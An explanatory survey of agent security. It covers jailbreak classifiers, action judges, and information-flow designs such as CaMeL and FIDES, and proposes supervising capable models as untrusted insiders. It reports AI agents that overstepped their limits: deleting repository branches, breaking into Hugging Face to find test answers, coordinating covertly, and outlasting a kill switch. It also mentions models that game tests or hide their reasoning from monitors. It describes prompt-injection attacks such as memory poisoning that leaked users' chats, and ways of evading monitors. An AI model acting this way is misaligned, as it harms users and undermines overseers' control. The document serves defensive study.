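A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. Developers run classifiers alongside the main model, so they can update them without retraining it. Anthropic has published the most detail about classifiers for jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden help from a model. The jailbreaks in this case seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Screening for prompt injections works in a similar way, although the user is then usually the victim rather than the attacker.

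*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes the first version. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that defined permitted and forbidden content, had a model generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The system needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Testers later got forbidden answers past it, partly because the output classifier did not receive the question and so could not recognise forbidden answers that looked harmless on their own.

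In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that receives the whole exchange and keeps checking while the model writes. This increased compute by half, so they added a lighter first check called a linear probe. As the main model processes each token, the probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and converts their sum into a probability of harm. Averaging over neighbouring tokens prevents one odd word from triggering the probe. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs almost no extra compute.

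In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system uses a weighted average of their two scores to decide whether to block the answer. It ran for a month on live traffic without acting on its decisions, and would have refused 0.05% of requests. It used about one fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier for whole exchanges.

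Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The first version had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and an intermediate version had five in 569,000. A single finding is too few to show that the final system is better than the intermediate one. Paid testers found no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions in either of the two later systems, but experts outside the bounty programme found some in the intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

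For agents, Anthropic trains similar probes to inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Such guards vary widely in quality. In Anthropic's browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### Judging an action before it runs

Anthropic's engineers keep a log of cases in which its agents went wrong without an attacker. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. A second model can catch such errors, as well as successful injections, by judging each proposed action before the runtime carries it out.

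Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic found that some developers turned these checks off, and it introduced "auto mode" as a compromise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a classifier reviews each tool call for potentially destructive actions, such as deleting many files. The classifier receives the user's requests, the proposed call, and rules about what counts as internal, what to block and what to allow. If it blocks a call, the runtime does not execute it, and a permission prompt can let the developer decide.

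The judge works in two stages to save money. A quick filter passes most calls and flags anything doubtful, and a slower model reasons about the flagged ones. gu-log (2026), a blog, relays Anthropic's test results for each stage:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an overeager agent | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
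| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but nearly triples the misses. If errors were independent, an agent making 100 calls per task would still be wrongly blocked at least once in about a third of its tasks at the remaining 0.4% false-alarm rate. At the 8.5% rate without the second stage, it would be wrongly blocked in almost every task, so accepting more misses is understandable. The miss rate depends heavily on the cases chosen. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test, built around ambiguous permissions, in which the judge missed 81% of unauthorised actions.

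In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. It also stopped charging those subscribers for the extra tokens, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. When it launched auto mode, Anthropic had advised developers to keep running the agent in an isolated environment.

### Whether the layers add up

Developers expect these defences to work best in combination. The Opus 5 system card argues that probes check incoming data and the judge checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to defeat both independently. The table below shows its results against adaptive attackers for models using extended reasoning. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

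| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (probes) | 200 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer (probes) | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing (probes and judge) | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The zero result led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result applies only with both guards switched on, and even if no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Scores also depend on the test. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, yet in July the newer Opus 4.8 failed in more than half of the coding scenarios.

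If two defences fail independently, their combined failure rate is the product of their separate rates. If 4% of attacks succeed against a model and a guard misses 5% of attacks, 0.2% would get past both. Critics object that a guard built from a language model may share the main model's weaknesses, so the same text could defeat both. The combined rate therefore depends on how often the guard misses attacks that have already beaten the model. In the worst case it misses all of them, and the full 4% get through.

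The available figures fall between these extremes. Guo and colleagues used the same model as defender and monitor, and the monitor reduced the human testers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. If the two groups of tasks were equally hard, the monitor missed about six in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's coding probes missed roughly a third.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past model-based defences. It points out that attackers repeatedly evaded defences for image classifiers, and that independent adaptive attacks have since beaten defences for language models.

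Defenders of layering reply that guards can be made to fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is good evidence that a guard's design affects how independent it is of other guards, although the data came from jailbreaks, not attacks on agents.

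*Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* describes another kind of separation, in which Anthropic's judge does not receive the results of tool calls, so instructions hidden in a file or web page cannot reach it directly. An attacker still has some indirect influence, because the manipulated agent writes the call that the judge reads. The judge also has less evidence to work with. In the case of the dishonest supplier, it would receive a request to handle invoices and a proposed message sending a contract to a company on file, and would have to decide whether the message was normal without having read the invoice.

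## The view that the model must be treated as untrusted

Ordinary software could stop the dishonest supplier from obtaining another supplier's contract without judging whether the message was normal. If a record listed who may read each contract, a program between the assistant and the mail server could block any email that would send one supplier's contract to another. It would do so regardless of how the invoice was worded or how the model interpreted it. People who hold the third view want an agent's security to rest on checks like this.

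*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and other organisations, sets out the position in full. An operating system has to stay secure whatever a program requests, even if the program was written to attack it. The paper applies the same standard to the model inside an agent. Designers should not assume that the model behaves well or that it pursues its own aims, and their security argument should still hold if the model is replaced with a different one. They should also expect the model to attack the monitor, so every interface the model can reach must withstand hostile use.

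The checks belong at what the paper calls the action boundary, where the agent opens files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. If the monitor blocks a prohibited action there, no security violation occurs, even if an attacker has completely taken over the model's reasoning. Developers who count how often a model falls for an attack are using a different measure of success. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a post on its developer site, takes the same view as the paper in its rule of thumb that an attacker or a mistake by the model can make an agent do anything it can do for its user.

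### Five principles and eleven attacks

The paper names five principles and checks eleven real attacks on agents against them.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each component has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Tamper resistance | Nothing outside the trusted computing base can alter it | 2 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request, with no way round | 3 |
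| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach places the policy forbids, even after the agent has legitimately read it | 11 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people who misread prompts, write loose policies or introduce bugs | 2 |

The counts come from the paper's summary, and its case descriptions add a few more failures. The coding agent Amp, for example, could edit the settings file that controlled which commands it could run without asking. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it exempted one that could also do so.

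The sample is weak evidence of how common each failure is. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and co-author of the related report by Christodorescu and colleagues, published ten of the eleven attacks. Many of them are demonstrations of data leaks, so it is unsurprising that information flow failed every time. For most of the cases, according to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build the full defence. A list of safe servers for a coding agent, for example, would have to change with each task.

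### False memories in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. In 2024, Rehberger showed that an attacker could use this feature to spy on users of the ChatGPT Mac app. When the app processed a document or website containing the attacker's instructions, it saved them as memories. From then on, it sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server. Closing the document and starting a new conversation didn't stop this, because the instructions were now stored in ChatGPT's memory.

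*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds three failures here. The app trusted its memory, which was supposed to hold the user's own preferences, but text from a stranger could change it. The app could contact any server, whether or not the user's request called for it. Nothing stopped information from going from the memory to a server that nobody had approved.

Each failure suggests a check that needs no understanding of language. A rule against saving memories derived from outside text would have confined the attack to one conversation, and a rule limiting which servers the app could contact would have stopped it from sending the conversations out. A well-trained model might also have ignored the attacker's text, but it would have had to do so every time, because one successful attack affected every later conversation.

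The rule about memories can block legitimate requests. A user may want ChatGPT to remember an address from a web page, but a system that tracks only the origin of text cannot distinguish this from the attack, so it needs a way to make exceptions.

### Why the monitor should not be a language model

A good policy for an agent depends on its task, which is described in ordinary language. One option is to have a second model write the policy or judge each action, as Anthropic's auto mode does. The paper accepts such models as an extra layer, but not as the component that security depends on.

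Its objection is that a model's failure rate on a test set doesn't bound its chance of failing under attack, because the attacker chooses the next input. Cryptography also fails with some probability, but mathematicians can bound that probability as long as certain problems are as hard as they believe. Removing the randomness from a model doesn't solve this, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can still give a wrong answer to slightly different text. Christodorescu and colleagues add that models work in a continuous space of numbers, which attackers can search methodically for harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation.

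A model that judges actions by their apparent purpose also has no written specification of which actions it should allow and when. Engineers can check a conventional monitor against such a specification, but without one, nobody can prove that the model will enforce the intended policy.

Another practical advantage of explicit rules is that removing a permission does not cause a correctly working monitor to allow anything it previously refused. A retrained model may start allowing actions that it used to refuse.

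The paper acknowledges a gap in the argument. A monitor enforces the policy it has, and that policy may not express what the user meant. In "Do not share sensitive data", for example, the meaning of "sensitive" depends on the context, and turning such instructions into enforceable rules is an unsolved problem. Advocates of model-level defence can fairly reply that this only moves the interpretation from the monitor to whoever writes the policy. But this still helps, because a person can write and inspect a policy before the attacker's text arrives.

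### A plan written before the invoice is opened

Much of the later work builds on CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it as a combination of two ideas. One is Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, so that the model that plans never reads untrusted text. The other is the capability, which in CaMeL means a record attached to each piece of data that lists its sources and permitted readers. The system works as follows:

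1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. It does not receive the contents of any mail, file or web page.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This reading model has no tools and returns the fact in a fixed format, such as an email address.
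4. The interpreter stores each value with its capabilities. Before each tool call, it runs a policy that examines the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and either allows or denies the call.

Suppose the employee in purchasing asks the assistant to send the details of each new invoice to the accounts department and to confirm receipt to the supplier. The plan might look like this:

```
invoice = read_newest_invoice()
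details = ask_reader("number, amount, due date", invoice)
send_mail(to=accounts, body=details)
send_mail(to=invoice.sender, body="We have received your invoice.")
```

The request for a contract in the extra line reaches only the reading model. Even if that model is completely fooled, it cannot call a tool or add a step to the plan, and no step in the plan opens a contract. It can only return false details. The accounts department might then receive a wrong amount, which somebody has to catch by other means.

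Separating the two models is not enough for every request. Suppose the employee also wants the assistant to send suppliers a copy of their contract when they ask. The plan now includes steps to open a contract and send it, and the reading model supplies the contract's name. A dishonest supplier could name a competitor's contract, and the assistant would send it while following the plan exactly.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between control flow and data flow. Control flow is the set of steps and the conditions under which they run, and fixing the plan in advance protects it. Data flow is the movement of values through those steps, which CaMeL protects with capabilities. In the example, the capability on the competitor's contract lists only the company and the competitor as permitted readers, so a policy that checks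 recipients against that list blocks the message to the dishonest supplier.

This handles the case that a list of approved addresses could not, but only if the company has recorded who may read each contract. If it has marked the whole folder as open to all suppliers, the check passes and the contract leaks. Data-loss prevention has the same weakness when nobody labels the documents.

CaMeL also works alongside a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing mail will let an injected instruction send sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the data came from. The paper also criticises using Python for the plans, because some of the language's features, including error handling, make programs hard to analyse in advance and weaken the guarantees about information flow. It recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions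 and a limit on how often a loop can repeat.

### How labels spread

CaMeL's capabilities are a form of information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory for agents. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it.

When a model produces new text z from inputs x and y, the label of z is the join of their labels, written ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y). The join is the least restrictive label that satisfies the restrictions on both inputs. For integrity, any untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, the join is the overlap of the two sets of readers. If A, B and C may read x, and B, C and D may read y, then only B and C may read z.

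Microsoft gives the example of a user called Alex who asks an agent to answer his mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not supposed to have them yet, has asked about them. The agent reads both messages before it replies to Marco. The reply may go only to people who are allowed to read both messages. Alex and Priya may read the first, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read both, so the system does not let the agent send the reply to Marco by itself. The same rule thus prevents an honest mistake even when no attacker is involved.

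Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against a policy. Two rules cover most cases. The first allows a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data played no part in the decision. The second allows data to go only to people who are allowed to read it. For tools that send data out, Microsoft's later designs require only one of the two rules to be met. A user can therefore tell the agent to send a confidential document to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but text from a stranger cannot cause the agent to do so.

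The trouble starts when an agent works for a while in one conversation. A language model mixes everything in its context, so nobody can be sure which inputs influenced a particular sentence. The safe assumption is that all of them did. Suppose the purchasing assistant has no hidden variables or separate reading model and deals with two suppliers in turn:

| What the assistant reads | Integrity of its next output | Who may read that output |
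|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The contract with supplier A | Trusted | The company and A |
| An invoice from supplier A | Untrusted | The company and A |
| The contract with supplier B | Untrusted | The company only |

After the fourth step, the assistant cannot even thank supplier A for the invoice, because the context is untrusted and A may no longer read anything the assistant writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. It suggests measuring how much each input influenced an output, for instance by removing the input and checking whether the agent's actions change. These less cautious labels would let the agent do more, but the guarantee would then depend on the quality of the measurement.

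Costa and colleagues prove that their system can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer can infer from the order of the agent's actions. If the assistant writes to a supplier only when a confidential report contains bad news, the supplier can infer the bad news from receiving a message. Lampson's confinement problem included such leaks, and preventing them all would mean forbidding almost all public actions after the agent had used secret data.

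### Hiding text from the planner

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, slows the spread of labels by keeping restricted data out of the planner's context. When a tool returns data that would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

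For example, a user may ask the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails, which FIDES hides in variables, and asks a reading model without tools to summarise them. The summary goes into another variable, which the planner passes to the messaging tool. No text from the emails influences the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient. One of the emails could still make the reading model return an empty summary.

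CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any tool runs, so it has to provide for every possibility. The planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time and can react to some of what it finds. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested in the emails, the planner can query the reading model for whether there is such a request and accept only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", the planner has the reading model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without seeing them.

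Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule against acting on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues therefore add the type of an answer to its label, so that a policy can reject free text but accept a yes-or-no answer, which is too short to carry an instruction. A stranger can still choose that answer and the details of the meeting, so such a policy is more suitable for a calendar than for payments.

Some tasks require the planner to read untrusted text directly. FIDES allows this, but the text then taints the context, so the monitor blocks later actions that require a trusted context. Two kinds of exception can relax the restriction. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and declassification permits the release of selected confidential data.

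*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates endorsement with an email that lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email before the agent reads it, they make one decision instead of approving ten separate actions. The researchers left out the equivalent shortcut for confidential data because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, and they preferred to ask about each message.

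Endorsement relies heavily on that single decision. If an employee endorsed the doctored invoice without reading it closely, the planner would receive the attacker's added request as trusted text. A digital signature could show who sent an invoice, but a genuine supplier can also be dishonest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore warns that proof of origin must not automatically confer trust.

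Microsoft worked with GitHub, a site that hosts programmers' code, to attach labels to material at the source. GitHub's server for agents now labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. These labels are simple to assign but coarse. A private repository may contain text that an employee copied from a stranger, and an agent would receive that text labeled as trusted. Microsoft's support for labels in GitHub's command-line agent is experimental and does not yet cover all of the agent's tools.

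### What the protection costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. The attacker's instructions appear in the material the agent reads. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives the number of successful attacks, after they removed misjudged cases, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

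| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Hidden variables only, with policy checks | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

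For comparison, the best probabilistic defence they tested had the model start by discarding tools that the task did not need. It let 20 attacks through.

The zeros are impressive, but they result partly from how the test was set up. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so no attack came from a source with the wrong label. They also did not count attacks that only changed the wording of a result, or actions that the policy permitted. The zeros therefore show that the monitor enforced its rules, but not whether a real company would label its data correctly or write rules that cover everything it cares about.

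Averaged over the four settings, the plain agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES with its policy checks about 50%. Most of this drop remained without the checks. FIDES then completed about 61%, mainly because GPT-4o was bad at working with hidden variables. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES without checks was only 6.3 percentage points behind the plain agent. This gap should continue to shrink as models improve.

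The rest of the loss is harder to remove, because the policy was meant to block many of these tasks. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the monitor then blocks the payment. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to decide what to do based on data it finds while working, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks.

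Accounts differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues, who work mostly at Microsoft, report that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%. Both can be true if the loss falls mainly on certain kinds of task, but a company that mostly does those tasks will not get comparable performance.

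Kolluri and colleagues also think that the usual comparison is unfair, because it compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that nobody would trust to work alone. They argue that products in practice ask a person to approve consequential actions, so a fair test counts those approvals. They built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and can try to avoid violations. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks each agent completed without any human approval, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

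| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Plain agent that must ask before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Plain agent with labels, which asks only when a check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

On this measure, system-level defence makes an agent more useful. With the newer o4-mini model and unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES at 75.7%, but needed only about half as many approvals.

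The strength of the argument depends on what an organisation would otherwise do. It is persuasive for a bank that insists on approving every payment, but weaker for the many programmers who have turned approvals off or use Claude Code's auto mode, because they already accept some risk by letting an agent act without asking. The test also assumes that people approve only what they should, although frequent requests tend to make them careless.

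### Screens, plans and groups of agents

CaMeL and FIDES need tools with meaningful names, such as "send mail", but an agent that operates a computer through its screen has only clicks and keystrokes. For web browsers, Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the messages between the browser and a website. These messages show what an action does, however the agent performed it, but desktop programs have no equivalent layer.

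Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark with simulated websites. They treated buttons and menus as trusted and hid anything written by the sites' users from the agent. Attackers diverted the plain agent in between 14.6% and 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent and asked for no approvals. However, the only two ordinary tasks were posting a comment and voting for a post. Neither required the agent to read the hidden text, so they were the easiest possible tasks for this design.

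Foerster and colleagues took on the harder problem of using a whole computer. Their planner writes a complete plan before any model reads the screen, with branches for possible situations. At each branch, a reading model describes the screen, and another model call, also kept apart from the planner, judges whether the description meets the plan's condition. The interpreter uses this yes-or-no answer to choose the branch. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The scores count a task as solved if any of a given number of attempts succeeds, so scores based on several attempts overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

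An attacker cannot add steps to such a plan but may be able to choose among the ones it contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A page that misleads the reading model can send the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for another situation, and from there to a malicious website. CaMeL's data policies would normally guard against this, but they do not work for clicks. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check. Both defenses are probabilistic, so here the design again depends on models that resist deception.

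CaMeLoT, the September 2026 extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any of it runs. CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time and may stop a task halfway through. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of every route the program could take, then uses a model checker, software that tests such diagrams exhaustively, to look for a route that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends a description of the problem to the planner, which can revise the plan before any tool has run.

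The method can also express rules about a whole task, such as a requirement to close every ticket that the agent opens. One example rule forbids any payment if untrusted text has influenced the recipient or the amount. This is sensible, but it would stop the purchasing assistant from paying any invoice, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The company would need an exception, perhaps for amounts that match an existing order. CaMeLoT also blocks some safe plans, because it simplifies loops in a way that includes routes the program would never take.

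Dividing work among several agents creates another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) finds that protecting each agent with CaMeL does not protect the group, because an injection that one agent encounters can influence the steps another agent takes. CaMeL's guarantee assumes a trustworthy request. If the purchasing assistant passes an invoice's details to an agent in the accounts department, and that agent treats the message as its user's request, the supplier's text reaches a planner. To prevent this, the message would have to carry its labels, and the second agent would have to respect them.

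### Tasks these designs cannot do

The clearest limit is on tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data. A supplier may ask in an invoice for a signed form, a reference number and a copy of the delivery note, and a good assistant would deal with all three. Under CaMeL, the planner would need to have anticipated each request. Under FIDES, the planner could either choose from a list of expected actions, or read the invoice and lose permission to act on it. Otherwise a person has to endorse the text or approve the actions. The same limit applies to an agent that learns how to use an unfamiliar service from its documentation, or fixes a fault by following advice on a public forum.

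These are often the tasks people want an agent for. But the designs suit much routine work, where the user knows the steps and only the details vary. Most of the office tasks in AgentDojo are of this kind. A company could reasonably use a fixed plan for invoices and keep a person involved in less predictable work.

The designs also do not prevent ordinary mistakes. If a user asks the agent to tidy up old files and the planner mistakenly writes a plan that deletes current ones, the labels do not block the plan because it was made from trusted data. For this reason, Kolluri and colleagues accept that people may still need to approve actions.

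A larger gap separates these systems from the position they are meant to carry out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumption about how any model behaves, whereas CaMeL, FIDES and PRUDENTIA all trust the planning model and protect it from outside text. A planner with harmful aims would write its plan in a trusted context, so a rule that permits any action decided there would allow the harmful steps. Fixed limits on what the tools can reach would still apply, but the labels, which record where data came from, would not reveal the harmful steps.

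## The view that capable models must be supervised as insiders or held back

The fourth group worries most about a planner with harmful aims, and assumes that any capable model might have such aims. They would supervise a capable model much as a company supervises an employee with access to valuable systems. They would also delay further training or release of some models until the developer can show that the safeguards are good enough. Control researchers study how to get useful work safely from models that might have harmful aims.

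The assumption is a precaution and doesn't require evidence that current models have hostile aims. Developers have reason to adopt it because they cannot yet verify how a model will behave. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxes during research.

### How companies handle insiders

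An insider has valid access and knows the organisation's routines, so companies arrange work to limit what one dishonest person can do. In a purchasing department, the employee who adds a supplier to the books should not also be able to pay that supplier. This separation of duties means that a fraud needs two people. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single act, such as a large payment that two managers must sign. Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of it among their eight principles, with the example of a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

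Companies also keep an audit trail that the employee cannot alter. If they suspect someone, they revoke that person's access before finishing the investigation, because the person could do damage while they wait for proof.

OpenAI has adopted or proposed a counterpart to each of these measures. Detectors and automated investigators separate from the model check its work. For approval, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers would review the safety argument for a training run and that any one of them could veto the run. For audit, The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to keep agents' transcripts in write-once storage. For revocation, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff are expected to pause an activity if monitoring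 flags a likely breach of a critical boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### Where the comparison fails

Separation of duties works because two different people would have to agree to cheat. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same faults, so having one copy approve another's payment is closer to having one person sign twice. Copies can also cooperate. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents used a shared server as a message board and divided up the work. Revocation has a similar problem, because the copy that replaces a suspended one has the same fault.

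Agents also act faster than human insiders. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up concerning activity, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to clear the most serious alerts. An hour would be a fast response to a dishonest employee, but an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. OpenAI's later guidelines recommend an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but attempts to stop an agent can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* mentions an incident in which a "kill switch" did not stop a rogue agent.

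The risk of losing their jobs or going to prison deters many employees. A model faces neither, and any legal liability falls on the company that runs it. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but this may teach a model to hide it. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward the model for leaving its intentions out of that reasoning, and the monitors that read it would lose that evidence.

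Motive is also harder to assess. Investigators can look into an employee's debts, grievances and outside contacts, but a model has no comparable life outside its work. Its written reasoning may be incomplete, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. The 2026 incidents also differ from the usual case of a disloyal employee. Green writes that the agents broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to a test they were taking. They were trying too hard to get a good score, so a supervisor looking for signs of resentment would have missed them.

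Some differences between models and employees help the supervisor. A developer can record everything a model writes, inspect its internal activity, and restart it many times from the same point to see what it does. Copying also helps, because a developer who finds a fault in one copy learns about all the others.

### Safety cases before training

Supervision starts once a model is running, but people who want some models held back also want the developer to meet a condition first, commonly stated as a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends them to decisions about whether to develop a model as well as whether to release it.

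A safety case requires the developer to present evidence that a project is safe, and reviewers look for gaps in it. Normally, a project goes ahead unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. The incidents of 2026 gave developers a reason to make a safety case before training as well as before release, because the models involved had caused harm during training and testing.

On 28 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. The proposal covers three kinds of safeguard:

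| Safeguard | What the developer would argue | Examples of what OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model is unlikely to attempt a prohibited action | Stop rewarding cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises tests |
| Containment | An attempt would fail | Use saved versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service it could touch |
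| Monitoring | Someone would stop an escape before it did harm | Monitor live, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically |

The argument can be written as a product of probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(escape, given an attempt) × P(not stopped in time, given an escape)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts an escape in one run in 100, that one attempt in ten gets past containment, and that staff fail to stop one in ten of those escapes. The risk is then one in 10,000 runs. Someone who treats the model as a hostile insider doesn't rely on its good intentions, so they assume it attempts an escape in every run, and the risk becomes one in 100. Containment and monitoring together would have to be a hundred times better to bring the risk back to one in 10,000. Their failure rates also have to come from tests against capable models, since a model skilled enough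 to escape may also be good at avoiding notice.

Nobody can yet estimate these numbers with much confidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

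Another weakness is that the proposed reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all of whom work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI tries to counter this by making the managers in charge of a run answerable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but an outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval would be a stronger check.

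### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI had already stopped work several times before it published the guidelines. Its first pause of the summer concerned an internal model trained for long tasks. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company explains that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that it failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. More pauses followed the Hugging Face break-in:

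| What OpenAI held back | When | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal access to the long-running model | Before 20 July | New kinds of failure | Limited access returned with new tests and monitoring |
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | July | The Hugging Face break-in | Runs resumed one by one under stricter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | To harden research systems and extend monitoring | The largest planned run was still on hold at the announcement |
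| Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Training resumed without internet access |
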